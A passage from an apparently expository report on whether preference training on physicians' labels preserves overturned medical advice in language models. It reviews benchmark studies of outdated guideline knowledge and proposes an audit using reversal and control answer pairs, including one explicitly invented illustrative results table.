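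We don't know whether physicians would vote that way. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers covering several readings of an unclear request, and 6.94 to answers asking for clarification. They did not compare either with a one-sided answer, and an unclear request is different from a medical controversy. HealthBench's criteria emphasize completeness, which offers some hope, but a consensus question like the one Med-PaLM's raters answered might count against an answer that dwelt on the doubts.

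The reference model may also favor the minority answer from the start, perhaps because its training text includes trials the raters had not read. This table shows how much of that advantage remains after training on the 70 to 30 vote.

| Answer B's share before training | At β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 63% | 42% | 0.08% |
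| 99% | 98% | 95% | 2% |

With a strong penalty, a reference model's clear preference for Answer B can outweigh the raters' votes. At β = 0.1, the reference model would have to favor Answer B by nearly 4,800 to 1 for the trained model to give both answers equal probability. Good medical text in the earlier stages of training therefore helps only if the later stage changes the model little, or if the physicians have read the same trials and vote accordingly.

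The best argument for amplifying the majority answer is that a confident majority is usually right. Suppose the majority is right on 90% of questions, in line with the rough estimate that one endorsed practice in ten is wrong, and that every vote splits 70 to 30. A model that always followed the majority would be right 90% of the time. A model that matched the votes would be right only 66% of the time, because it would often give the minority answer when the majority was correct. Favoring the majority also helps to remove random error, as Slocum and colleagues point out. Raters disagreed on 37% of pairs in the chat data they used, and much of that disagreement was probably random. But Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in their data reflected real differences in taste or interpretation, so how much this helps depends on the data.

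For a factual question, then, a developer has good reason to let the majority decide which recommendation comes first. But training can also hide how much experts disagreed. At β = 0.1, a model would give the majority's answer almost every time, whether cardiologists had split 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. Unless the reply mentions the disagreement, a doctor could ask each question a hundred times without learning which answer 30 cardiologists in 100 would have rejected.

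## Testing whether models hold on to outdated medical advice

If training froze medical opinion, language models should keep giving advice that the profession has dropped. Researchers have tested this with questions whose accepted answers changed, and found the models partly out of date. In one test, GPT-5 chose the current guideline's advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time. When given the new guideline, models seldom repeat the old advice outright, but they often leave out part of the change. These tests can't show whether an outdated answer came from physicians' labels or from text the model learned from earlier in training.

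### Reviews that changed their verdict

Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear, and sometimes the conclusion changes. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (*Facts Fade Fast*, 2025) used those changes to test eight language models. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had a small OpenAI model turn each one into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of those. Two annotators, one a physician, checked all 512 by hand.

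Each model saw only the question and had to pick a verdict. The researchers marked its answers twice, once against the newest verdict and once against the verdict it replaced. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for finding the questions that deserve a given verdict and for not giving that verdict to others.

| Model | F1 against the old verdicts | F1 against the new verdicts | Answers that matched the old verdict |
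|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Vladika and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. Six models scored higher against the old verdicts than the new ones, by 0.2 to 4.8 points, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored higher against the new ones. Choosing at random among the three verdicts would match the old one a third of the time, and the models matched it 32% to 41% of the time.

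Some of these gaps could come from how cautiously a model answers. The old verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, and the new verdict was for 160. A model with no medical knowledge that always answered "not enough information" would match the old verdict 46% of the time and the new one 31%, and its F1 score would be 5.2 points higher against the old verdicts. A model that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher against the new ones. Most of the gaps in the table are smaller than these two differences.

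The 237 questions also differ from medical reversals because the earlier reviews had not endorsed a treatment. In 2011, for example, Cochrane said large trials were needed to determine whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and in 2019 it found that they may help a little. A model that still gives the 2011 answer is out of date, but it isn't recommending a treatment that failed.

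Other cases look more like a model repeating an old endorsement. In 2014 a Cochrane review strongly supported giving probiotics to premature babies to prevent a dangerous bowel disease. The 2023 version rated the evidence as low to moderate and concluded that more large trials were needed. Mistral answered that probiotics work and cited the 2014 review. An answer can also be wrong without being outdated. When asked about preventive malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease, Llama answered that doctors don't recommend them. The paper presents this answer as outdated, but it matched neither the 2006 review, which had found very little direct evidence either way, nor the 2019 review, which found the drugs beneficial.

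The paper's best evidence that models lag behind comes from the full set of 16,501 questions, where five models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' main training text runs into 2023, so their knowledge cutoffs can't explain poor scores on reviews from 2017 or 2018. Vladika and colleagues suggest that training text covers newer reviews less. They could partly check this because the developers of OLMo publish its training text. The titles of older Cochrane reviews appear there more often than the titles of newer ones, presumably because other writers have had longer to cite them. The questions based on newer reviews may also be harder, which the study did not rule out.

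The five models the researchers tried did better when given newer text, which was the abstract of the first result from a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers. Their F1 scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but the highest was still only 42.

### Superseded guidelines

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test that seems at first to contradict this one. The test, called TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions built from guidelines that had changed. Each question describes a patient or a clinical problem and asks what a named organization's guideline from a named year recommends. The options are the current advice, the superseded advice, two plausible answers that match neither guideline, and "I don't know".

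One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with diabetes, a fatty liver, a large waist and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. She is not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, which set the threshold at a BMI of 25. The 2024 guideline also includes waist size and organ problems in the criteria, so the correct answer is that she has clinical obesity.

The table shows what six of the 14 models chose when the question named the newer guideline.

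| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Either of the other two treatments or tests | Don't know, or no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

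Every model chose the current advice at least about twice as often as the old advice. But when GPT-5 chose wrongly, it picked the old advice five times as often as the two other wrong options combined. This is probably partly because advice that a professional society once gave is more believable than an option a question writer made up.

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the superseded advice correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidelines, depending on the model. The models should have done better on the old guidelines than on the new ones if training had simply frozen an earlier state of medicine.

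A flaw in the questions may exaggerate the drop. The language model that wrote them started from the current recommendation, and both versions of a question share the same options. In a printed example about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the current advice is the longest and most detailed option, and the scenario mentions the recommended automation. A model that picked the most thorough-looking answer would get the current version of that question right and the historical version wrong.

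### Knowing an answer but not its date

The two studies are compatible if a model tends to learn one main answer to each question and connects it only loosely to a date. Suppose guidelines on 100 topics have changed, and a model has learned the current advice on 75 and the old advice on 25. If it ignores the year in the question, it will score 75% on current guidelines and 25% on historical ones. Its historical accuracy is then a third of its current accuracy, which is within the range Guan and colleagues measured, even though its advice is out of date on a quarter of the topics.

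If the year in a question had no effect on a model's answers, the model's score on the historical questions would equal its share of superseded choices on the current ones. Dividing that share by the share of current choices, using the published figures, gives a rough estimate of 17% to 51% across the 14 models, close to the 25% to 54% that the researchers observed. Much of the collapse could therefore occur because the year has little effect on the models' answers.

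The year named in a question does have some effect on the stronger models' answers. In a separate run, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidelines and 37.7% on historical ones. It can't have chosen the old advice on more than about 20% of the current questions, so naming the earlier year must have changed many of its answers.

Another experiment tested more directly whether models knew when advice had changed. The researchers took guidelines with exactly two versions, turned the old and new advice into statements, and asked models whether the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026 agreed with each statement. A model that knew the history would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so for about 4% of the guidelines. For 13%, it accepted the new advice and rejected the old in every year, even before the new advice existed, and it never did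 the reverse. For most of the rest, its answers fluctuated from year to year with no sensible pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, accepted only the new advice for 15% of the guidelines and only the old for 13%.

The 15% in the table is therefore a better guide than the historical accuracy to how often a model gives outdated advice. Outdated advice may be more common in practice, because patients don't name the guideline they want, and a question that mentions 2024 hints that the newest advice is the right one. *Facts Fade Fast* gave its models no such hint.

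As in the other study, Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became newer, with no sudden drop at a model's knowledge cutoff. They too suggest that this happens because newer advice appears less often in the training text. Such a model can be accurate on most current medical advice but lag behind on this year's changes.

Search tools gave mixed results. With ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on historical ones. With Biomni, a biomedical research agent, its accuracy on current guidelines fell to 76.6%. In one failure the researchers traced, the model had found the right Spanish guideline on a type of stomach tumor but also other documents, which they think misled it.

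### Giving the model the new guideline

A failed search could mean that a model didn't find the new advice or that it found the advice and didn't follow it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed the first possibility in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They extracted 1,709 individual revisions from the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench and named the set ChronoEvo. For each revision, they gave a model the old recommendation, its year and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and asked it to write the updated recommendation.

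Among other things, GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognized the revision, meaning that it reflected the direction of the change, and whether it fully applied the revision, meaning that it included every clinically important part. For example, Guan and colleagues extracted a change in a Spanish guideline's advice on "watch and wait" for rectal cancer. In this approach, doctors monitor patients whose tumor has disappeared after the first treatment instead of operating on them. In 2021 the guideline reserved it for trials and a few selected patients, but in 2025 it recommended offering it as an option when the disappearance is well documented. An answer that recommended offering it to patients after their first treatment would recognize the revision but not fully apply it, because it would leave out the well-documented disappearance that makes waiting safe.

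The figures below cover five of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, missed some part of the change in about one answer in five. Larger models did better overall, but within a model family, the gap between recognizing a revision and fully applying it barely narrowed with size. Qwen3's gap was 32.3 points with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 30.8 points with 32 billion.

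Zeng and colleagues studied retention in detail only for Qwen3 4B, their main model. It kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and failed to fully apply the revision in 41.5%, so keeping old advice can account for at most about one in seven of its failures. Omissions were among the common errors, and the instructions may have encouraged them, because they required concise answers while full marks required every important detail. Qwen3 4B was also less likely to fully apply a new recommendation the longer it was.

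Models retained outdated advice more often for some kinds of revision than for others. The odds in the last column account for differences such as the length of the recommendations and the years between guidelines.

| Kind of revision | Answers that kept outdated content | Adjusted odds, compared with additions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in strength or certainty | 16 of 149 (10.7%) | 4.4 times |
| Advice extended to more patients | 11 of 104 (10.6%) | 3.6 times |
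| Advice restricted to fewer patients | 6 of 65 (9.2%) | 3.5 times |
| New recommendation added | 16 of 541 (3.0%) | 1 |

Changes to how doctors carry out a procedure also had higher odds, at 2.6 times. Additions are an easy comparison because the earlier guideline often had no advice on the point for a model to repeat. The counts are small, so the order of the first three rows could easily differ in another sample.

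Changes in the strength of a recommendation matter for medical reversals because a guideline panel can weaken a recommendation instead of dropping it. A model can name the right drug but miss that change, which leaves the reader thinking the profession is more certain than it is. ChronoEvo groups these downgrades with recommendations that became stronger, so its figures don't show which direction is harder for models.

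ChronoEvo includes 75 cases in which a guideline dropped advice without replacing it, which is close to the strict definition of a reversal that Gholami and colleagues used in gastroenterology. Qwen3 4B fully applied 72% of these withdrawals, the highest rate for any kind of revision. When new advice replaced old, it recognized 94.5% of the changes but fully applied only 41.1%. The rates across all 12 kinds of revision did not differ significantly overall, so the difference between withdrawals and replacements is only suggestive.

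Zeng and colleagues also tried instructing Qwen3 4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old advice. Retention fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full application rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Such an instruction can make a model repeat old advice less often, but it does little about missing conditions and doses.

Because GPT-5 had helped extract and check the revisions and grade the answers, the researchers asked two surgeons to judge 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers. The surgeons were slightly stricter, finding that 52% fully applied the revision, compared with 57% according to GPT-5. They judged 61 of the other 144 answers to be clinically wrong, so more than half of the incomplete answers were still medically acceptable.

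This is fairly good news for outdated advice. Giving the model the right document should correct most late errors, which are those that published evidence already contradicts. But the test supplied that document every time, and in practice someone has to find it and know that it applies.

### Asking models how strong the evidence is

A model that can't predict which practices trials will overturn could still flag for readers when the evidence for a practice is weak. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models can do this. The study ran 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four evidence grades from high to very low, through 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The claims included 395 of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found in their search of three journals. The study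 graded these "high", because they had been standard practice, and marked them false, because trials had overturned them.

Each model first had to state the grade in words. Sixteen models gave usable answers, and their median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades. Showing them eight worked examples didn't help.

The study then tested whether the grade could be predicted from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Tayebi Arasteh fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict the grade and tested it on 3,093 claims not used in the fitting. For the models that had given usable answers, the prediction was right 47.1% of the time, which suggests that a model's activations contain information about the strength of evidence that is missing from its answers.

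The comparison gives the linear reading an advantage, because the formula could learn from its training claims how common each grade was and the models could not. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time. A fairer measure is whether claims with better evidence tend to get higher grades. The linear reading still did better on this measure. Its correlation with the true grade was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with −0.03 for the stated grades without examples and 0.08 with them.

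Further tests showed that the linear reading mostly reflected the claims' wording. The study scored it by AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks claims with a given grade above the others, where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. The reading from activations scored a median of 71.8. A classifier that only counted words and short sequences of letters scored 78.9, and adding the activations lowered its score. The smallest model gave the best reading. The formula scored 52.0, barely better than guessing, when it was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third.

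The way the study built its claims helps explain why their wording predicted the grades so well. A preventive-care claim was typically nine words long, and a reversal 130. The reversals also summarized the trials that had overturned the practice. One describes a Sri Lankan trial of locked boxes for storing pesticides, reports that the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning, and ends by calling this a reversal. Reversals made up 395 of the 513 claims graded "high", so a word counter could find most of those claims by looking for long passages that contain the word "reversal".

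The same flaw makes the reversals a poor test of outdated belief. The study marks the Sri Lankan passage as false, but the passage accurately reports a trial, so a model would be right to accept it. The "high" rating for the earlier evidence is also doubtful. The same rule would have given a high rating to the 1987 belief about suppressing extra heartbeats, even though that belief rested on a surrogate outcome.

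About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Their grades came from software that estimated each trial's risk of bias. Claims in the top quarter counted as "moderate", the middle half as "low" and the bottom quarter as "very low". The models saw only a sentence about the trial's finding, and even a cardiologist couldn't tell from that sentence how the software had ranked the trial's methods. So the result doesn't show that models can't grade a well-known recommendation, such as one for a drug that several large trials support.

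Tayebi Arasteh proposes using the reading from activations to flag weakly supported claims for review, a task on which it reached an AUROC of 69.2. A developer sorting physicians' labels would do about as well with the word counter, which takes less compute. The developer would need to test either method on their own material first, since the reading from activations did not generalize to a new grading system.

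### Training text or expert labels

All four studies tested models after training had finished, when anything learned from medical text was mixed with anything learned from people's preferences. None of the studies established which models, if any, had been trained on physicians' labels.

The limited evidence on causes points mostly to the training text. Accuracy falls gradually for newer reviews and guidelines, as expected if models learn best what they see most often, and the counts from OLMo's training text fit this explanation. Extra training on biomedical papers, including abstracts of the Cochrane reviews, did not solve the problem for PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral. Both matched the old verdict about 37% of the time, much like the general models.

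Vladika and colleagues mention preference training only once, as a possible explanation for GPT-4o's style. GPT-4o mentioned Cochrane in 2 of its 16,501 answers, while DeepSeek V3 did so in 901. GPT-4o usually wrote that "studies" had shown something, and they suspect it learned to do this from people's preferences. If so, raters may have made outdated answers harder to spot without making them more common, because a reader who sees a dated source, such as the 2014 review Mistral mentioned, at least knows to look for a newer one.

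The studies would also have missed the most likely effect of training on a reward, which is to amplify a majority view. Detecting this requires asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers. Most of these tests instead used a setting that makes a model always give its most likely answer, so a model that would otherwise give the old advice 51% of the time looks the same as one that would give it 99% of the time.

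Most of the models are also older or smaller than those now in use. The newest in *Facts Fade Fast* came out in January 2025. The evidence-grade study used no model above 70 billion parameters, and the retention figure of 5.9% comes from a model with 4 billion. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol, the most recent model tested. Newer models may give less outdated advice, but this isn't guaranteed. On TempoMed-Bench, GPT-5 correctly identified far more of the current guidelines than GPT-4o did. Yet among answers that chose either the current or the superseded advice, GPT-5 chose the superseded advice 18% of the time and GPT-4o 14%, partly because GPT-4o so often answered that it didn't know.

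Separating the two causes would require training copies of one model on labels that favor different advice and comparing their answers with the original model's. A study that fine-tuned models on preferences for current advice comes closer to that design.

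## Isolating the effect of preference labels

Preference training can make a language model's medical advice more current if the preferences favor current advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in three small models in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, using labels they derived from guidelines. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of physicians' own labels. Such a test would score answers about overturned practices with a reward model, and with a language model before and after training. Existing lists of medical reversals supply most of the material for this test, but all their trials are older than the labels developers now use.

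### Training models on current advice

Wu and colleagues took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025. For each one, they wrote a contradictory "pseudo-outdated" version by changing the kinds of detail that guideline revisions change, such as a blood sugar threshold, an age range, the choice of drug, or the strength of the wording ("should" in place of "may"). A language model then worked each original and altered recommendation into 11 patient scenarios, most of which added a complication such as a patient who had diagnosed himself. The model being tested had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the 4,290 scenarios.

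Wu and colleagues invented the old advice in ConflictMedQA, so the test shows whether a model can spot a wrong recommendation, but not whether it still favors what doctors used to believe. Testing that requires real revisions, like the 1,709 that Zeng and colleagues collected. Wu and colleagues first called the test DriftMedQA and wrote of outdated advice, but the published version refers to incorrect recommendations, which fits what the test measures.

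None of the seven models tested was good at both accepting the current advice and rejecting the invented advice. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the invented ones. Ministral 8B rejected 80% of the invented recommendations but endorsed fewer than half of the current ones. GPT-4o had the highest average across the two tasks, 65%. A model that endorsed everything or rejected everything would have scored 50%.

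The researchers then applied direct preference optimization to Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B. In each training pair, the preferred response endorsed the current recommendation and the rejected response endorsed the invented one. Training continued until the model got all 195 pairs right. Separately, they tried retrieval, giving the model the two current recommendations most similar to the scenario. These included the right one 92% of the time.

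Preference training alone raised the average score of all three models, and combining it with retrieval raised the scores further. Self-contradiction changed less consistently. Among the pairs where Llama 3 8B endorsed at least one version, it endorsed both 45% of the time before either method was applied, 43% after preference training, 70% with retrieval alone and 26% with the two together. For Ministral 8B, the rate rose from 34% to 40% with retrieval alone but fell to 10% with both.

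Llama's 43% suggests that correcting a model's labels may not fix the model. Llama had memorized the right choice for all 195 pairs, but when the same advice appeared in a patient's story, it contradicted itself almost as often as before. These patient scenarios also came from the 195 recommendations used in training, so the gains may not extend to other advice.

Still, the experiment shows that preference training doesn't inevitably preserve old opinion. The method raises the probability of the response the label favors, relative to the other, whether or not the label is right. Wu and colleagues didn't try swapping the labels, but doing so would presumably have taught the models the invented advice. Whether preference training preserves old opinion therefore depends mostly on how often real labels favor practices that trials have overturned.

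### Writing the answer pairs

An audit could begin with the 396 reversals in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, which summarizes each one in its supplement. For each reversal, the auditor would write a question and two answers, one that endorses the old practice and one that doesn't.

One entry concerns the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube threaded into an artery of the lungs to measure pressures there. In a trial of 413 patients with heart failure, those who got the catheter spent no more days alive and out of the hospital than those whose doctors relied on clinical assessment, and more of them had adverse events (21.9% compared with 11.5%). The question could ask how to guide treatment for a patient hospitalized with severe heart failure. One answer would recommend the catheter because direct pressure readings help the team adjust the drugs.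 The other would recommend repeated clinical assessment because it helps the team adjust the drugs without an invasive line. The patient should resemble the trial's participants, but neither answer would mention the trial.

The two answers should match in length, layout and confidence, because reward models respond strongly to style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. When answers differed in vagueness or jargon, the models' choices conflicted with the majority of human raters more than half the time. Vagueness is a particular risk here because an answer that advises against a treatment can easily become too heavily qualified.

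If the audit used only reversals, a model that distrusted every established practice would get a perfect score. The audit therefore also needs control pairs about practices that trials have reaffirmed, where the endorsing answer is correct. *A decade of reversal* counted 138 reaffirmations. The later search could supply more, but someone would first have to separate positive from inconclusive results among its 1,229 other trials of established practice.

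Some reversals can also show whether a model favors the old practice or favors doing something over holding back. In the catalog, cognitive behavioral therapy beat a sleeping pill for insomnia, and bypass surgery on a stopped heart did at least as well as surgery on a beating one. In each case, both possible answers recommend a treatment. If a reward model favors old practices only when the alternative is to hold back, it probably has a bias toward action.

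### Scoring the pairs

The reward model scores both answers, and the auditor records which one wins and by how much. For the language model, the auditor can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, or ask the question many times and count the recommendations. Comparing probabilities takes less compute, but an answer's probability can change greatly in training even if the model would almost never write it. Counting replies avoids this problem. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* when comparing models word by word, and gave less weight to words that neither model was likely to produce.

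Christian and colleagues also show why the audit needs scores from before preference training. A reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it started from. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models.

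A reward model that favors an overturned practice may have learned to do so from medical text, before it was trained on any labels. To isolate the labels' effect, a developer can train two reward models from the same starting point, one with the physicians' labels and one without, and compare their scores.

A large change in the language model's answers can result from a nearly even split among the physicians. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either answer before training, and afterward is nine times as likely to endorse the old practice as to give the other answer. By the reward formula, with a penalty weight β of 0.1, a gap in scores of only 0.22 would produce that shift, and this gap corresponds to a vote of about 55 to 45.

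### Splitting the pairs by date

How to interpret a wrong preference depends on whether the trial reported its results before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, and before or after the physicians gave their labels.

| | Trial reported before the labels | Trial reported after the labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the knowledge cutoff** | The model and the physicians could both have known. A label for the old practice is a late error. | The model may have read the result, but the physicians could not have. Old labels may pull the model back to the old practice. |
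| **After the knowledge cutoff** | The physicians could have known, but the model could not. Good labels can bring it up to date. | Neither could have known. A label for the old practice is an early error. |

The top right cell is the clearest test of whether labels freeze medical opinion. It applies when a developer reuses stored labels to train a newer model, as if someone in 1990 had trained a model on cardiologists' choices from 1987.

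The catalogs can't fill that cell for current models because their trials appeared between 2001 and 2018, before Google's clinicians rated Med-PaLM. Nearly all of them therefore belong in the top left, and an audit built on them can find late errors but not early ones. The 2019 search found about 36 reversals a year across three journals. If that rate has held, searching three more recent years would add about 110 pairs.

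Training cutoffs are also uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers announce with those given in models' own answers and those inferred from testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, the announced cutoff was January 2025 and the one in the model's answers was April 2024, while testing detected two breaks, in February 2023 and December 2024. Leaving out trials whose results came out within a year or two of the supposed cutoff would be safer.

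### Reading the results

With 396 pairs, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 110 pairs, the margin is about 9 points. For a comparison before and after training, the margin depends on how many pairs switch. If 60 of the 396 switched toward the old practice and 30 switched away from it, the net rise would be 7.6 points, with a margin of 4.6 points. These figures treat each pair as independent, but the catalog includes some practices more than once, so the true margins are somewhat wider.

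The results below are invented. They show how often five imaginary language models might prefer the answer that endorses the established practice. This figure should be low for reversals and high for reaffirmed practices.

| Reversals, before and after training | Reaffirmed practices, before and after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 45% | 85% → 86% | Training revived practices that trials had overturned. |
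| 30% → 45% | 70% → 85% | Training favored established practice in general, right or wrong. |
| 45% → 44% | 85% → 86% | The outdated advice was there before preference training. |
| 45% → 20% | 85% → 60% | Training taught the model to distrust established practice. |
| 45% → 25% | 85% → 87% | Training corrected outdated advice. |

The reward model's scores help to check these explanations. In the third row, if the reward model preferred the old practice in 65% of the reversal pairs, the labels might contain the error, and a strong penalty might have kept the language model close to where it started. If a developer later weakened the penalty, the error could appear in the language model's answers without any change to the labels. In the first row, if the reward model rarely preferred the old practice, the auditor should look for a cause other than the physicians' medical judgment, such as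 a style of answer that happened to score well.

### Memorized, mislabeled and recognizable pairs

Some reversals are so famous that almost any model will get them right. Hormone therapy after menopause was among the most prescribed treatments of the 1990s, and the trials that discredited it as a way to prevent chronic disease were widely publicized. A good score on that pair is little evidence that a model will get the lung catheter right. An auditor could count how often each trial's title appears in a published body of training text, as Vladika and colleagues did for Cochrane reviews, and report results for the obscure trials separately.

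Differences in wording between the reversals and the controls can also distort the comparison. Tayebi Arasteh's test of evidence grades is the closest existing study to this audit, although it did not score a reward model or involve any training. Among its claims with the highest evidence grade, every true claim came from a public health task force and every false one came from the list of reversals. The source's style alone was enough to separate true claims from false ones almost perfectly, so the study excluded that comparison.

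Another data set in the same study avoids the problem by reversing the direction of a trial's finding, which gives a true and a false claim in the same style. An auditor can use this method to write questions and then check them with a simple word-counting classifier. If the classifier can distinguish questions about reversals from questions about controls, a language model probably can too, and the questions need rewriting.

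Disputed reversals are harder to handle because the supposedly wrong answer may be right. The insomnia trial, for example, had only 46 patients across its three groups, and the catalog's compilers expected other researchers to reclassify some entries. The main result should therefore come from the 209 reversals that systematic reviews confirmed, even though this widens the margin to about 7 points. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists another 64 from cancer journals, but no pooled analysis supports 41 of them.

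### Labeling before the trial reports

A prospective test would avoid most of these problems. The developer searches a trial registry for ongoing studies of established practices, writes the answer pairs, and has physicians label them. The developer then stores the labels and the models' scores and waits for the trial results. Because those results don't exist yet at the time of labeling and scoring, neither the physicians nor the models can have memorized them.

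The aim is to learn whether the scores distinguish practices that later fail from those that hold up. If the reward model favors both equally strongly, the labels contain no useful warning. If it favors the failures less, the physicians' doubts were informative, and a developer could select answers with narrow score gaps for review.

Such a test needs many trials. At the published reversal rates of 24% and 40%, a set of 200 practices would produce between 48 and 80 reversals. If 60 failed and 140 held up, the scores would have to reach an AUROC of about 59, where 50 is guessing, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Some trials would be inconclusive or never finish, so the developer would need to start with more than 200.

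Models may become unavailable before the results arrive. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 11,628 reports and finds that the average lag between a model and its evaluation grew from about 4 months to 18 months in three and a half years. Among randomized trials, 62% evaluated a system whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, and only half specified the version. Researchers running a prospective test should record the exact version and save its scores and a large sample of its replies on the day of labeling. The labels will remain useful because a developer can train a newer reward model on them and score it against the same trials.

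Physicians who know that a practice is being tested in a trial may hedge more than usual, so it would be better not to tell them why they are being asked these questions. The practices will also be more doubtful than average, because researchers chose to test them. The results would show how well labels predict trial results, but not how often labels are wrong across all of medicine.

### Models trained only on older text

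Researchers who don't want to wait could use a language model trained from the beginning only on text that predates the result. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 2004 is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such an instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a modern model on old documents doesn't create a real cutoff either.

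Several such models exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of Polish ones, lists these among others:

- ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers wanted to test financial forecasts without letting the model see the future.
- TiMaGPT has twelve small versions, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.
- Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

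The largest models tend to have much earlier training cutoffs. Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. TypewriterLM's developers checked the cutoff by measuring how probable the model rated descriptions of dated events. It assigned lower probabilities to later events, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the years.

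ChronoGPT is the best fit for studying the reversals because its versions span the years of nearly every trial in the catalogs. For a trial that reported in 2005, a researcher could take the 2004 version, train one copy on preferences for the medical consensus of 2004, and leave another copy unchanged. Asking both copies about the practice the trial tested would show whether the preference training made the model's answers favor it more than the literature of the time already had. None of the models described here has a cutoff of 1987, so the experiment couldn't include the CAST drugs.

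The preferences are the weak point, because nobody was collecting physicians' labels of model answers in 2004. Researchers could construct substitutes from the guidelines then in force, but physicians might not always have followed them. Researchers would also have to exclude modern models and raters, since either could introduce later knowledge. TypewriterLM's developers addressed a similar problem by taking the responses in their instruction data directly from historical documents. Nobody appears to have used any of these models to study medical reversals, and the smaller ones may not give medical advice coherent enough to test.

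## Collecting labels that can be revised

A cardiologist's 1987 vote for encainide included nothing that would have helped anyone find it after the CAST results came out. Without that information, old opinions can persist through several rounds of retraining. A developer can make votes correctable by recording each vote's date, the claim it depends on and the evidence for that claim. This takes more of physicians' time, and it works only for claims that someone later tests.

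### How old votes outlast new evidence

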